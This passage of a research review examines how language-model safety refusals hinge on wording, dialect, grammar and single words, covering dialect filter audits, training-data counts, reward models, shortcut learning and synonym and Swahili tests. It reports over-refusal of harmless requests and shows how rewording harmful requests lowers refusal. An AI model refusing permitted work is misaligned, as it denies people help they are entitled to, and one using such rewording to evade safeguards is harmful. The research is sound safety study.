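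For the other two filters, typos explain more of the effect than the audit's general conclusion suggests. Typos alone raised LatentGuard's flags on harmless prompts by 2.5 to 5.2 points. AAE and Singlish raised them by just over a point more than typos of the same size did, Jamaican English raised them by less than its typos did, and Chicano and Indian English lowered them. The Moderation API's detection fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, and typos of the same size lowered it by 2.8.

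Typos and dialect match only in distance. Typos damage words, including the words that make a prompt look harmful, while a dialect version keeps most words whole and may add new ones. In one harmless pair, a boy on a skateboard doing a "dynamic jump trick" became a boy "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", where "sick" is slang rather than dialect, and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. In another, an "unmade bed" became an "unmade bed all messed up". An unknown part of the 16.8-point effect may therefore come from slang and negative words that GPT-5.4 added rather than from the grammar of AAE.

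Kim and colleagues had a second model translate the rewritten prompts back into standard English to check that they kept their meaning. The moderation flags for the originals and the back-translations agreed in 98.9% of pairs. This is good evidence that they did, but a translator that turns "sick" back into "impressive" will hide the additions that affected the filter.

This filter's errors nearly disappeared when Kim and colleagues retrained the same architecture on a balanced mix of dialects, which suggests that the errors come from its training, not its design.

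### Singlish safety data

Singlish is the one non-standard English for which researchers have built a sizeable safety benchmark. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a set of 1,341 Singlish texts, and ran 13 safety filters on it. They took 553 texts from Singaporean web forums, turned forum comments into instructions for another 495, and generated the remaining 293 with language models that searched for texts on which existing filters fail. They then translated the whole set into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

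Filters for harmful text vary widely in their F1 scores on Singlish. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Google's Perspective API, which many sites use to moderate comments, scored 37.8, the open filter WildGuard scored 78.9, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.7.

WildGuard scored only about seven points lower in Singlish than its published 86.1 on standard English benchmarks. DuoGuard, a much smaller filter, fell much further in Singlish, from 74.9 to 42.3. Chua and colleagues illustrate the weakness of current filters by comparing WildGuard's 86.1 with its 47.3 on RabakBench, but 47.3 is an average over four languages and is low mainly because WildGuard scored 39.0 in Malay and 2.3 in Tamil.

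A second difficulty is that 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every text would get an F1 of about 87, higher than any score above. Filters that flag freely can therefore score well on this set, and F1 is a poor measure of how often they flag harmless Singlish. Chua and colleagues do give an example of this error, in which most of the filters treat a stock Singlish exaggeration, used to vent frustration, as a serious sign of self-harm.

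RabakBench also has no standard English version of each text, so it can't measure the gap between scores on Singlish and standard English. A low score may reflect Singlish grammar, local references, or harder examples, since Chua and colleagues chose about a fifth of the examples because filters fail on them. As with the image filters, no chat model had to decide whether to refuse anything.

### Poor comprehension

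Poor comprehension is the only candidate explanation that has little to do with refusal training. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, provide the best evidence that African American English (AAE) causes comprehension problems. They converted 2,850 multiple-choice exam questions and 1,333 logic puzzles into AAE and gave both versions to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and five smaller open models. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

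All seven models did worse in African American English. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science, from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics. The average drops across the models in these subjects were about 11, 10 and 7 points. On the logic puzzles, the average drop was only about 4 points.

Part of the loss may come from the conversion into AAE, since a model may get a question wrong because the conversion changed its meaning. When Zhou and colleagues turned the AAE questions back into standard English, 93.7% had the same meaning as the originals. The remaining 6.3% is not much smaller than the loss in science and mathematics, but the conversion into AAE probably changed fewer questions than that, because some of the changes will have happened on the way back.

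In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) translated a set of questions into AAE and a West African variety of English and report a notable drop in accuracy for one of the two. Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages by native speakers of ten kinds of English and found worse replies and limited comprehension, as summarised in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026). Weak comprehension would be unsurprising, since AAE makes up less than 0.2% of the documents in major pretraining collections, by an estimate that Haq and Saldías cite.

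The effect of poor comprehension on refusals is less clear. A model that misses the harm in a request but understands enough of the rest may give a harmful answer. If it understands very little, it will give a useless answer or none, and most scoring methods count that as safe.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, found an extreme case of the second kind in Hausa, a West African language with more than 200 million speakers. They gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Gemini model they used as a judge counted every reply as a correct refusal but rated 96.2% of the replies as low in quality. Qwen did little better on 200 harmless prompts, scoring 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the perfect refusal rate mostly reflects the model's weak Hausa, which left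 it unable to write anything harmful.

Hausa is a separate language, and a model that struggles with it may have no trouble with AAE or Singlish. GPT-4 Turbo still answered about 70% or more of the AAE exam questions correctly. A typical harmful request is much shorter and plainer than an exam question on law or philosophy, so a model would probably misread it less often. I suspect poor comprehension explains little of any dialect gap in large recent models and rather more in small ones. But this is an inference from old models and other tasks, and settling the question would require measuring comprehension and refusal in the same models with the same dialect text.

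A simple test could show whether poor comprehension explains the difference in refusals. A model that doesn't understand a dialect should do badly on ordinary questions in it, and any harmful answers it gives should be poor. If it answers ordinary questions as well as it does in standard English but refuses at a different rate, comprehension is not the cause.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the models wrote simpler explanations when the question was in AAE. These were 4.6 to 11.2 points easier to read on a standard readability scale from 0 to 100. Misreading a question wouldn't obviously make the explanation simpler, so the models may instead be adapting to the kind of person they infer the writer to be. If so, a dialect can change a model's behaviour even when the model understands the question.

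### Who writes the dialect text

Almost all of these studies use dialect text generated by a language model. This is cheap and allows pairs of texts that ideally differ only in dialect. But a model asked for AAE may produce a caricature, in which case the study measures responses to the caricature rather than to AAE.

Prompts written in African American English (AAE) differ in how much they rely on respelling. Kim and colleagues' prompts contain forms that imitate pronunciation, such as "an'", "da" and "lil'". Haq and Saldías use "wif" and "lil'", and their instruction begins with "Yo". None of this is grammar. Zhou and colleagues wanted AAE as people write it, so they followed the advice of earlier research and left such respellings out. Their conversion prompt lists 11 grammatical features with an example of each. Native speakers preferred the result to that of an earlier converter, which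 relies on respelling, in 74 to 79% of comparisons, but its realism score was only slightly higher, at 7.97 out of 10 compared with 7.62.

The instructions that Haq and Saldías print don't match their own description of the dialects. They justify the Singlish version by the particle "lah", dropped subjects and a special use of "one", but the printed sentence has "leh", keeps its subjects and uses "one" as an ordinary number. The AAE sentence contains the words "hit with a me a quick", which is not grammatical in any dialect and is presumably an editing slip. They acknowledge that their prompts are not natural speech and say they wanted only to test strong dialect signals. Even so, a speaker of each dialect should have read the sentences first.

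Machine translation also affects which requests end up in a study. GPT-5.4 refused to rewrite some harmful image prompts, and Kim and colleagues kept only those it rewrote in all five dialects. Their audit therefore probably under-represents the worst prompts and may misjudge how the filters handle them.

Kondapally and colleagues avoid the problem by working in the opposite direction. They start from 2,019 real tweets that an earlier project had identified as AAE with high confidence and had paid crowd workers to rewrite in standard English. The dialect text is therefore natural, and any artificiality is in the standard English versions. It would be hard to do the same for harmful requests, because few people post them in public, but native speakers could write them.

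Their results also cast doubt on the judges in other studies. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated the AAE tweets as less intelligent, less polite, less articulate and more aggressive than the standard English versions with the same meaning. The differences grew when the models rated both versions side by side.

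Kondapally and colleagues did not test refusals or harm scoring, but most refusal studies use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and that model is often given the user's request as well. If it rates AAE as more aggressive, it may rate the same reply as more harmful when the request is in AAE, which would inflate the measured harmful compliance rate for AAE. If it misinterprets the dialect, it may miss harm and deflate the rate. Researchers can remove much of this risk by giving the judge the standard English original of each request, whichever version the tested model received, and by having speakers of the dialect check a sample of the verdicts.

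## The wording of requests in post-training data

The simplest explanation for these gaps is that safety data consist almost entirely of blunt commands in standard English. Researchers can check this in open training data, but so far they have counted commands and questions much more carefully than dialects.

### Where harmful prompts come from

Developers can pay people to write harmful prompts, have a language model generate them from a list of forbidden topics, or pick them out of logs of real conversations. All three methods probably narrow the range of wording, though there is little published evidence on how much.

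Crowd workers paid to write a quota of unsafe requests don't want the answers, so they can simply state the harm. Someone who really wants help with a fraud might hint at it or invent a backstory. Developers also say little about who these writers are. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the same lack of information about the people who rank answers for preference data, which makes it hard to know how many of those rankers speak a dialect such as AAE.

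A language model that generates prompts tends to write tidy standard English unless the developer asks for something else, and it may refuse to write some prompts. When Klerings and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B reword safety prompts for a training experiment, they dropped any prompt it had failed to reword after five attempts. This filtering is most likely to remove the most blatantly harmful prompts.

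Logs contain real slang, dialect and typing errors. But a developer has to pick out the harmful messages, usually with an automatic filter, and the audit of image-prompt filters showed that such filters can react to dialect. Mire and colleagues cite studies in which AAE speakers describe switching to standard English to get better results from speech recognisers and chatbots. Even a log of everything users typed would therefore contain less dialect than those users speak.

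### Commands in three open corpora

Klerings and colleagues analyzed the grammar of the post-training data for Olmo-3, Tulu-3 and Apertus, a Swiss family of open models built for many languages. They used an automatic parser to label the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question, and as active or passive. The table gives the percentage of commands.

| Corpus | Supervised tuning | Preference stage | Reinforcement learning |
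|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87 | 81 | 84 |
| Apertus | 59 | 81 | none |
| Tulu-3 | 73 | 82 | 60 |

Between 96 and 97% of the sentences are in the active voice. Prompts are usually commands, but in two of the eight cells about four in ten are questions.

The method probably overstates the share of commands. A message that asks a question and then adds "Answer in one word" counts as a command, because only the last sentence determines the label. The parser was almost perfect on the reworded test requests, but those are short, clean sentences, whereas training prompts often include pasted documents, code or exam questions. The labels also leave out conditionals, the form on which all 16 models did worst, so the counts can't show how rare conditionals are in training. Klerings and colleagues acknowledge that conditionals and nominalised requests would need a separate analysis.

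The models with the largest and smallest style gaps don't fit the explanation that a shortage of questions in training caused the gap, since a higher share of commands should then produce a larger gap. Apertus has the lowest share of commands in its supervised tuning data (59%), yet Apertus 8B has the largest gap of the 16 models (71 points). Tulu-3 70B has the smallest gap (15 points), although 73% of its supervised prompts are commands. This comparison uses supervised data because Klerings and colleagues tested Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 models after each training stage and found that the gap was already there after supervised tuning. Later stages widened it for some grammatical forms and narrowed it for others.

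This comparison is weak evidence either way. Three corpora are too few to establish a correlation, and the two models differ in much more than their post-training data. One has about nine times as many weights as the other, and they started from different pretrained networks. The ten-attempt rate also exaggerates some gaps and compresses others. The Apertus figures leave out its non-English prompts, which could affect how it refuses in English. Klerings and colleagues ran each model with its recommended system prompt, if it had one. Tulu-3's prompt describes the model as "helpful and harmless", while Apertus had no prompt. Tulu-3's prompt may have reduced its gap, whatever was in its training data.

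### The safety data on their own

The counts in the table cover every request in a corpus, and most of those are instruction data, so they can't show that the safety data are mostly commands. Klerings and colleagues looked at the safety data separately and report that in Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 these are more evenly split between commands and questions than the rest of the corpus. They don't say this about Apertus.

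This is evidence against the simple version of the claim, at least for two of the three corpora. Klerings and colleagues respond that the rest of the corpus contains so many commands that it outweighs the more balanced safety data and ties refusal to the command form. It is hard to see how this would work, because the ordinary commands come with helpful answers and so, if they teach the model anything about commands, should teach it to answer them.

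About 10% of Tulu-3's supervised data are safety data. Suppose half of these are commands (an invented figure, in line with "more balanced"). Out of 1,000 prompts, 100 would then be safety prompts, split into 50 commands and 50 questions. Since about 730 of the 1,000 are commands, the other 900 prompts would contain about 680 commands and 220 questions.

| | Safety prompts | Ordinary prompts | Safety share |
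|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 50 | 680 | 6.8% |
| Questions | 50 | 220 | 18.5% |

A model that decided whether to refuse from sentence type alone would refuse questions more often than commands, because safety prompts make up a larger share of the questions than of the commands. Safety prompts make up that larger share whenever the safety data contain a smaller proportion of commands than the ordinary data. Yet the models refuse harmful commands more reliably than harmful questions, so the mix of sentence types in the whole corpus can't be the cause by itself.

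The cause could still be how sentence types are paired with answers inside the safety data. If the harmful requests are mostly commands and the near-harmful ones, which come with proper answers, are mostly questions, a model could learn to answer alarming questions even though commands and questions are equally common overall. Nobody seems to have counted these pairings in the three corpora. According to Klerings and colleagues, an earlier study found a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text, where particular question words in the fine-tuning data went along with the safety labels. Rewriting safety data in more sentence forms changes how a model refuses, so the wording does appear to matter, but the published counts don't show what is wrong with it now.

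### AAE in pretraining data

Dialect is already scarce in pretraining data. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) searched 12 open pretraining corpora for African American English (AAE). They used a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles the writing of different demographic groups. It was built from tweets and census data on the neighbourhoods the tweets came from. AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the corpora, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

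Part of the shortage comes from filtering, because developers discard much of the web text they collect before training on it. C4, the collection behind Google's T5 model, exists with and without a blocklist that removes pages containing certain offensive words. According to Deas and colleagues, the blocklist cut the number of AAE documents by 37%, from about 447,000 to 281,000, and the whole collection by about 8%. Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, but 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove AAE than standard American English.

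Much of the text the classifier flagged as AAE wasn't AAE. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics judged 1,054 of the flagged texts from C4. They found identifiable AAE features in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The readers also thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features from the filtered version were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of these didn't look as if a person had written them, and some came from companies imitating AAE on social media. The classifier will also miss some AAE in documents that are mostly standard English, but the true share of AAE is probably below the reported figures.

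A model therefore sees little AAE in pretraining, and some of what it sees is caricature. This may help explain the comprehension losses on exam questions, but it doesn't determine how much AAE is in the safety data, because developers don't usually draw harmful prompts from pretraining text. If Olmo 3 Instruct's roughly 110,000 supervised safety prompts contained AAE at the rate the classifier found in C4, about 80 of them would be in AAE.

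### Reward models and dialect

A reward model that handles dialect badly could pass the problem on to the chat model that learns from its scores. Mire and colleagues tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply. They converted the prompts and both replies into AAE with rule-based programs that change grammar and spelling. All 17 models picked the better reply less often in AAE, by an average of 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

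Some of the errors involve refusal. One reward model preferred a refusal when a standard English prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN, but preferred the reply that gave a PIN when the prompt was in AAE. Another model made the opposite error. It preferred a sympathetic answer when a standard English prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down, but preferred a refusal when the prompt was in AAE. Mire and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show which error is more common. RewardBench covers both helpfulness and safety, and the 4-point average doesn't separate them.

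The evidence that reward models prefer standard English depends on which AAE texts they score. All 17 models scored standard English replies higher than the same replies converted to AAE by programs, usually by a wide margin. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 texts by AAE speakers, mostly tweets, against standard English versions that people had written. On these texts, six models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE and two showed no clear preference. The conversion programs may have produced odd text, since AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of the respelling step at only about 3 out of 5. The test on human-written texts is also imperfect, because reward models normally score replies to prompts and these texts had no prompts.

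More consistently, all 17 reward models preferred a standard English reply to one converted to AAE, even when the prompt was in AAE. Training on such scores would push a chat model towards answering everyone in standard English, which affects how it writes but not which requests it refuses. A chat model would therefore usually answer an AAE prompt in standard English, but Mire and colleagues measured accuracy with the replies in AAE too, so their test was unrealistic in this respect. It is still unknown how well reward models choose between a refusal and a harmful answer when the prompt is in AAE and both replies are in standard English.

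A reward model's mistakes on prompts in African American English don't affect training if the training data contains no such prompts. They would affect it once a developer added some, which is one reason to check the reward model before writing more varied safety data.

Mire and colleagues come closest to counting dialect in safety data. They ran the same classifier on up to 30,000 examples from each public preference set used to train the reward models, and found consistently low scores for AAE. One of the sets, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, is a safety set, but they report only an average for each reward model's combined training data, so it has no score of its own. The classifier gave an average AAE score of 0.06 to the standard English replies in RewardBench, 0.10 to the replies converted to AAE and 0.39 to the human-written AAE texts. Low scores therefore rule out a set made up largely of natural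 AAE, but a few hundred AAE prompts among 30,000 would hardly change the average.

Nobody seems to have published a count of dialect in any laboratory's safety data, open or closed. These data are very likely almost all in standard English, but this is an inference from how developers produce prompts and from the scarcity of AAE elsewhere in training. A researcher could check the open corpora in a few weeks by running the classifier over the safety prompts and having AAE speakers read whatever it flags. The speakers are essential because most of the text that the classifier confidently flagged as AAE in C4 was not AAE.

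## How a model comes to refuse by wording instead of intent

If a model's pretraining data included slang, dialect and legal drafting, safety training on standard English commands alone could teach it to refuse harmful requests in every variety it understands. But the same examples fit other rules just as well. If every harmful request in the data is a command, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests phrased as commands" give the same answer on every training example and have the same training loss. The two rules differ only on requests missing from the data, such as harmful questions, so which one the model learns depends on which the training procedure reaches more easily.

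In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to refusal. It separates a prompt's intent from its surface features, such as alarming words and the markers that chat software puts around each message. A network can detect a single word or marker more easily than intent, which depends on how the parts of a request combine. Networks tend to learn easy features first (simplicity bias). Once those features predict the training answers well, the errors that drive learning shrink, so further training does little to teach the harder feature (gradient starvation).

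### A worked example with two features

A very small classifier shows the ambiguity. It scores each request and refuses when the score is above zero:

$$s = w_h h + w_c c + b$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the intent is harmful, and $c$ is 1 if the intent is harmful and the request is a plain command. Otherwise each is 0. The training data contain harmful commands, which should score at least +1, and harmless requests in any form, which should score at most −1. Many choices of weights satisfy this, so we take the one with the smallest $w_h^2 + w_c^2$. Gradient descent tends towards this solution in linear classifiers of this kind.

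For harmless requests both features are 0, so $b \le -1$. For harmful commands both are 1, so $w_h + w_c + b \ge 1$. With $b = -1$, the two weights must add up to at least 2. The sum of their squares is 4 if all the weight is on intent (2 and 0) or on the joint feature (0 and 2), but only 2 if the weight is split evenly (1 and 1). The classifier minimizes this sum, so it gives each feature weight 1. A harmful command scores $1 + 1 - 1 = +1$, a harmless request scores −1, and a harmful request in any other form scores $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, which is on the boundary.

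If the training data also includes harmful requests in another form, again with a target of at least +1, they require $w_h - 1 \ge 1$, so $w_h$ must be at least 2. The joint feature is then unnecessary, so the weights become 2 and 0, and every harmful request scores +1 whatever its form.

If $c$ simply marked commands, it would get no weight, because the training data also contain harmless commands with helpful answers, as the open corpora do in large numbers. The example therefore works even if commands are common among ordinary requests, but it requires a network that can represent "harmful and phrased as a command" as a feature of its own. We can't tell from refusal counts alone whether real networks do that.

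The score of 0 also depends on the two features being equally easy to use. Suppose $c$ takes the value $k$ instead of 1 when it is present, so that a larger $k$ means a more prominent feature. A harmful request in another form then scores

$$\frac{1 - k^2}{1 + k^2}$$

which is −0.6 for $k = 2$ and +0.6 for $k = 0.5$. A prominent surface cue leads the classifier to answer the reworded request, and a faint one leads it to refuse, although the training data are the same in both cases. Gemma-2 2B refused 76 of 100 harmful requests phrased as conditionals, which looks more like a $k$ below 1.

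Unlike the classifier in the example, a real network builds thousands of its own features and starts safety training with whatever it has already learned about harm. Real training also stops early and includes mislabelled examples. The classifier gives every unseen form the same score, whereas models refuse passive questions and conditionals at quite different rates. So the example shows that narrow data allow this failure, but it can't predict how large it will be.

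### How one cue produces both errors

The joint feature could be replaced with an ordinary surface cue, such as an alarming word that appears in every harmful training request and in no harmless one. The weights would still be 1 and 1 and the bias −1, but this cue can also appear in harmless requests outside the training data.

| Request | In the original data? | Score | Score after adding harmless requests with the word |
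|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | yes | +1 | +1 |
| Harmful, without it | no | 0 | +1 |
| Harmless, with the word | no | 0 | −1 |
| Harmless, without it | yes | −1 | −1 |

Weight on a word that is common in harmful requests raises a harmless request containing the word to the refusal boundary, while a harmful request without the word falls to the same boundary. The same weight therefore causes both over-refusal and missed refusal. Adding either harmless requests with the word or harmful requests without it to the training data fixes both errors.

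This also makes it harder to distinguish a threshold shift from lost sensitivity. Removing the word lowers the scores of harmful and harmless requests by the same amount, so comparing the two wordings would show a pure threshold shift. But within each wording, harmful and harmless requests are only one point apart, while a classifier that used intent alone would put them two points apart. Moving the cut-off would not widen that gap.

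### Refusal triggers learned from safety data

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which harmless cues safety training teaches a model to refuse. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had been altered to stop it refusing, and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each request, removing the harmful part and keeping everything else. For example, a request about stealing papers from an office filing cabinet became one about getting the papers out legally. They call the harmless cues left in the rewritten requests refusal triggers.

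The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though four fifths of the training loss came from harmless examples. In a run with no harmless examples, it refused all of the cleaned-up requests, but this shows little because nothing in that training rewarded an answer. Without harmless examples, the small classifier would also refuse everything, with both weights at 0 and a bias of +1.

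Xue and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned-up requests to different degrees. Rewording that kept all the content left the refusal rate at 70.6%. Dropping one element of the content lowered it to 64.3%, and dropping elements freely lowered it to 45.4%. The refusals therefore depended mostly on leftover content, such as offices and filing cabinets, and hardly on the exact words. Relying on that content is still a shortcut, but the result is weaker evidence about style than the term "linguistic cues" suggests. The rewordings were presumably all in standard English, so they don't show how slang or dialect would have affected refusals.

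Triggers can't explain all the refusals that followed this training either. When Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless data, the model refused 57% of everyday chat requests and 96% of school mathematics problems. These have little in common with the harmful training requests, so the model's general tendency to refuse must have risen too. When they replaced the 22,000 instructions with 248 of the cleaned-up requests, each with a helpful answer, refusals fell to 1% of the mathematics problems and 21% of the chat requests, still above the 5% of chat requests the model had refused before safety training.

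Unlike in the small classifier, the repair made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 85.7% before any safety training. Some of the earlier refusals had apparently depended on the triggers, and the model didn't fully learn to attend to intent instead. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so all these rates are rough, but the differences in over-refusal are far too large for that to matter.

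Liu and colleagues provide evidence that a model can learn several shortcuts separately. After they applied supervised safety training to a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, its average over-refusal rate on three test sets rose from 1.7% to 48.7%. The model also became dependent on the chat markers around the user's message. Removing them lowered the share of harmful requests it handled safely by an average of 12.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 before the training.

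They tried two remedies, separately and together. The first adds harmless requests built around the words that most affect the model's refusals. The second trains the model to give the same safe reply when the markers are hidden.

| Training | Over-refusal | Loss of safety without the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 48.7% | 12.8 points |
| With harmless requests around sensitive words | 28.0% | 14.4 points |
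| With consistent replies without the markers | 48.0% | 4.8 points |
| With both | 33.7% | 3.6 points |

Each remedy fixed the shortcut it targeted but left the other roughly unchanged. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, the first remedy roughly doubled the loss without the markers, from 6.5 to 12.9 points, which suggests the model may have switched from one easy feature to another. By analogy, adding questions to safety data might not improve how a model handles slang or dialect.

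Building the harmless requests around randomly chosen words still cut over-refusal to 35.3%, so much of the gain came from having harmless examples close to the harmful ones, rather than from the choice of words. The remedy also lowered the share of harmful prompts handled safely from 90.2% to 85.9%, a drop similar to the one Xue and colleagues found.

Liu and colleagues also tracked training during reinforcement learning. The reward, over-refusal and dependence on the markers all rose quickly in the first 40 steps. Dependence on the markers then fell while over-refusal kept rising. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal had nearly vanished. This pattern is consistent with gradient starvation, but other explanations fit the same curves, and Liu and colleagues offer the mechanism as an intuition backed by a simplified model.

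### Replacing a single word

The most direct evidence about wording comes from *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026). They tested eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights. They took harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the models refused, replaced one word in each with a harmless synonym, and sampled ten answers to each version. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the drop depended on which word was replaced.

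Swapping in a synonym tests wording only if the request stays the same, and many of the synonyms changed the request. Zhang and colleagues had two models that took no part in the rewriting, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judge whether each edited prompt still asked for the same thing. The table gives the range across the eight models, first for all edits and then for those both judges accepted.

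| Prompts | Edits judged to keep the request | Fall in refusal, all edits | Fall in refusal, accepted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, same edits for every model | 61% and 79% | 3 to 28 points | 2 to 16 points |
| Harmless, word chosen for each model | 33% and 53% | 5 to 29 points | 5 to 20 points |
| Harmful | 58% and 71% | 8 to 23 points | 1 to 10 points |

The right-hand column is the better estimate of the effect of wording. Its values are smaller than the headline range but still well above zero for most models. It also shows that the same kind of edit lowers refusal of harmless and harmful requests alike, as the small classifier predicts.

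The drop in refusals of harmful requests overstates the danger. The researchers counted only explicit refusals, so a reply that changed the subject counted as an answer. By their separate measure, harmful content in the replies rose by at most 4 points. About a quarter of the harmful prompts had no harmless synonym for the key word, because that word named the harm itself.

In another experiment, they added one unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful prompts that the models had often answered, and refusal rose by 10 to 49 points. This rise may not be just a reflex to the word. In a similar test on harmless prompts with one model, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. The model may have misread a strange sentence, which is a different fault from refusing a request that it understood.

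Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that safety training created the sensitivity, because they tested only finished models. The before-and-after comparison in the trigger experiments provides some of the missing evidence, although it used a different model and mostly measured content.

### English refusals that disappear in Swahili

Translating a sentence changes nearly every word but keeps most of its meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, like "A [group] is known for...", in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

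The refusals were concentrated on a few groups, with race and ethnicity accounting for 104 of the 169. Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these match 30, 20 and 15 out of 169, so they are probably shares of all refusals. If so, with 50 sentence frames for each group, GPT-5.2 would have refused about 60% of the English sentences about a Black person. A drop from about 60% to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

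The study counts all 169 refusals as false because the sentences are neutral. That is debatable, since an unfinished sentence about what a group "tends to" do invites a stereotype, and the study's judge found one in 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions. On the race sentences, the rate was 39% in English and 51% in Swahili. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, leaving them out raises the English rate to about 47%, so the lack of refusals in Swahili may account for most of the difference between the languages. Refusing by wording would then make the model refuse some sentences it should complete and complete others it should refuse.

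The Swahili result is consistent with refusal that depends on English words, but the model's weak comprehension of Swahili could also contribute. Google's translation service produced the Swahili sentences, and native speakers found wrong vocabulary and tense errors in them. Zhang and colleagues claim that the asymmetry has nothing to do with translation quality. That claim is too strong because a garbled group name may not trigger a refusal. Refusals that depend on vocabulary should carry over much better to a dialect of English, which shares most of its words with standard English.

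### Grammar as a cue

Models can learn surface cues other than vocabulary. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested grammar in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They wrote 21,606 training sentences stating facts from Wikipedia, and perfectly confounded grammar with subject matter by giving each type of fact its own syntactic template (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). For example, facts about which country a place is in always had one sentence pattern, and facts about genre always had another. They then trained the 1-, 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on these sentences.

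With the familiar pattern, the models completed 92 to 94% of the facts correctly. When Shaib and colleagues put the same facts into a pattern from another subject, accuracy fell to 40 to 51%, and the largest model lost the most. Accuracy with the familiar pattern stayed at 90% or more even when key words were swapped for their opposites, which should have made the sentences wrong. The models had learned the pattern as part of the task because the data never separated the two. The small classifier's problem therefore also occurs in a real network, although the task here was recalling facts.

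The evidence for models in general use is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy on a sentiment test was 69% with familiar sentence patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues couldn't see its training data, so they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, and some of the gap comes from that sorting. They also found that sentence patterns borrowed from other parts of the training data could make one small model refuse harmful requests more or less often.

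### When wording is evidence of intent

Some dependence on wording is reasonable, because a request rarely states its full purpose and a careful human reader also takes hints from the phrasing. In 57 of the harmless-request prompts in the word-replacement study, a phrase such as "without getting caught" affected refusal most. Deleting it lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points, but also changed what the user seemed to want. A model that ignored such a phrase would be a worse judge of intent.

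Bayes' rule gives the size of the reaction that a word can justify:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{word})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{word})} = \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose that 2% of real requests are harmful, and that a word appears in 30% of the harmful ones and 3% of the harmless ones (invented figures). The word then raises the probability of harm from 2% to about 17%, which may justify some caution but not a refusal every time. But if the safety data contain the word only in harmful requests, it always indicates harm in training, and a model trained on those data would react to it far more strongly than its real use warrants.

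Over-refusal benchmarks deliberately break the link between alarming words and harm, so a model that sensibly uses those words to judge harm will make more mistakes on these tests than with ordinary users.

Models don't seem to weigh words as a sensible reader would. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tried 24 words they expected to reassure a model, including educational and professional ones. No group of these words reliably lowered refusal, and some words that suggested containment raised it. A single word at the end of a prompt is weak evidence of a legitimate purpose, so a model has good reason to discount it. A change in refusal is harder to defend when two judges agree that the request is the same.

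Grammatical form and dialect are even weaker evidence of intent. A question about the past sometimes suggests historical interest, so a model might reasonably be more willing to answer it with history, but harmful instructions are just as usable whether the user asked for them with a command or a question. A person's dialect reflects where and among whom they grew up and is no evidence of what they intend to do with the answer.

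## How ordinary instruction tuning makes a style a cue to comply

The instruction data that make up most of post-training can also teach a model to associate certain wording with complying. If nearly every request for a bulleted list in the data comes with a helpful answer, the model may learn to treat that kind of request as a sign that it should answer, whatever the list is about.

### Formatting phrases in harmful requests

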